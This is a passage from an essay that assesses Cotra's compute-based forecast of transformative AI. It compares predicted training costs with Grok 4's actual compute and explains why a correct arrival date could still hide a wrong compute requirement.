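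Alexander's side would need to show that the corrected model predicts something new. Crox chose the new growth rates after seeing five years of data, so their plausible date of about 2030 is weak evidence. The original inputs provide a stronger test because they were chosen in advance. Commenters on Yudkowsky's post noted that Cotra forecast training runs costing $1 billion in 2025, whereas superforecasters in 2022 expected $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million by 2050. Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $560 million at Epoch AI's 2023 price of compute, adjusted for its later estimate that performance per dollar rises 49 per cent a year. Cotra's forecast was therefore too high by a factor of about two, while the superforecasters' figure for the year before was 16 times too low.

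That is a success, since few people in 2020 expected companies to spend so much. But good forecasts of investment and chip prices only help predict when a given amount of compute will be available, not how much transformative AI needs. A forecaster could therefore be right about spending and prices and still be wrong by decades about when transformative AI will arrive.

As compute grows, it gradually tests estimates of the requirement, starting with the lowest. Assuming threefold yearly algorithmic progress, Grok 4's training compute was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP in 2020 terms. This is ten times the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, and Grok 4 did not transform the economy, so the lowest part of her range now looks unlikely. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year, it will reach about 10^34 FLOP by 2030, close to the median of her medium-horizon anchor.

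Even a correct date would need the same check. If transformative AI arrives in 2030 with about 10^34 FLOP of effective compute, Alexander will have good grounds for saying that only the growth rate was wrong. If growth slows and it arrives that year with only 10^31 FLOP, the corrected model's date will be right but its compute requirement will be a thousand times too high, and the critics will be right that its success was luck.
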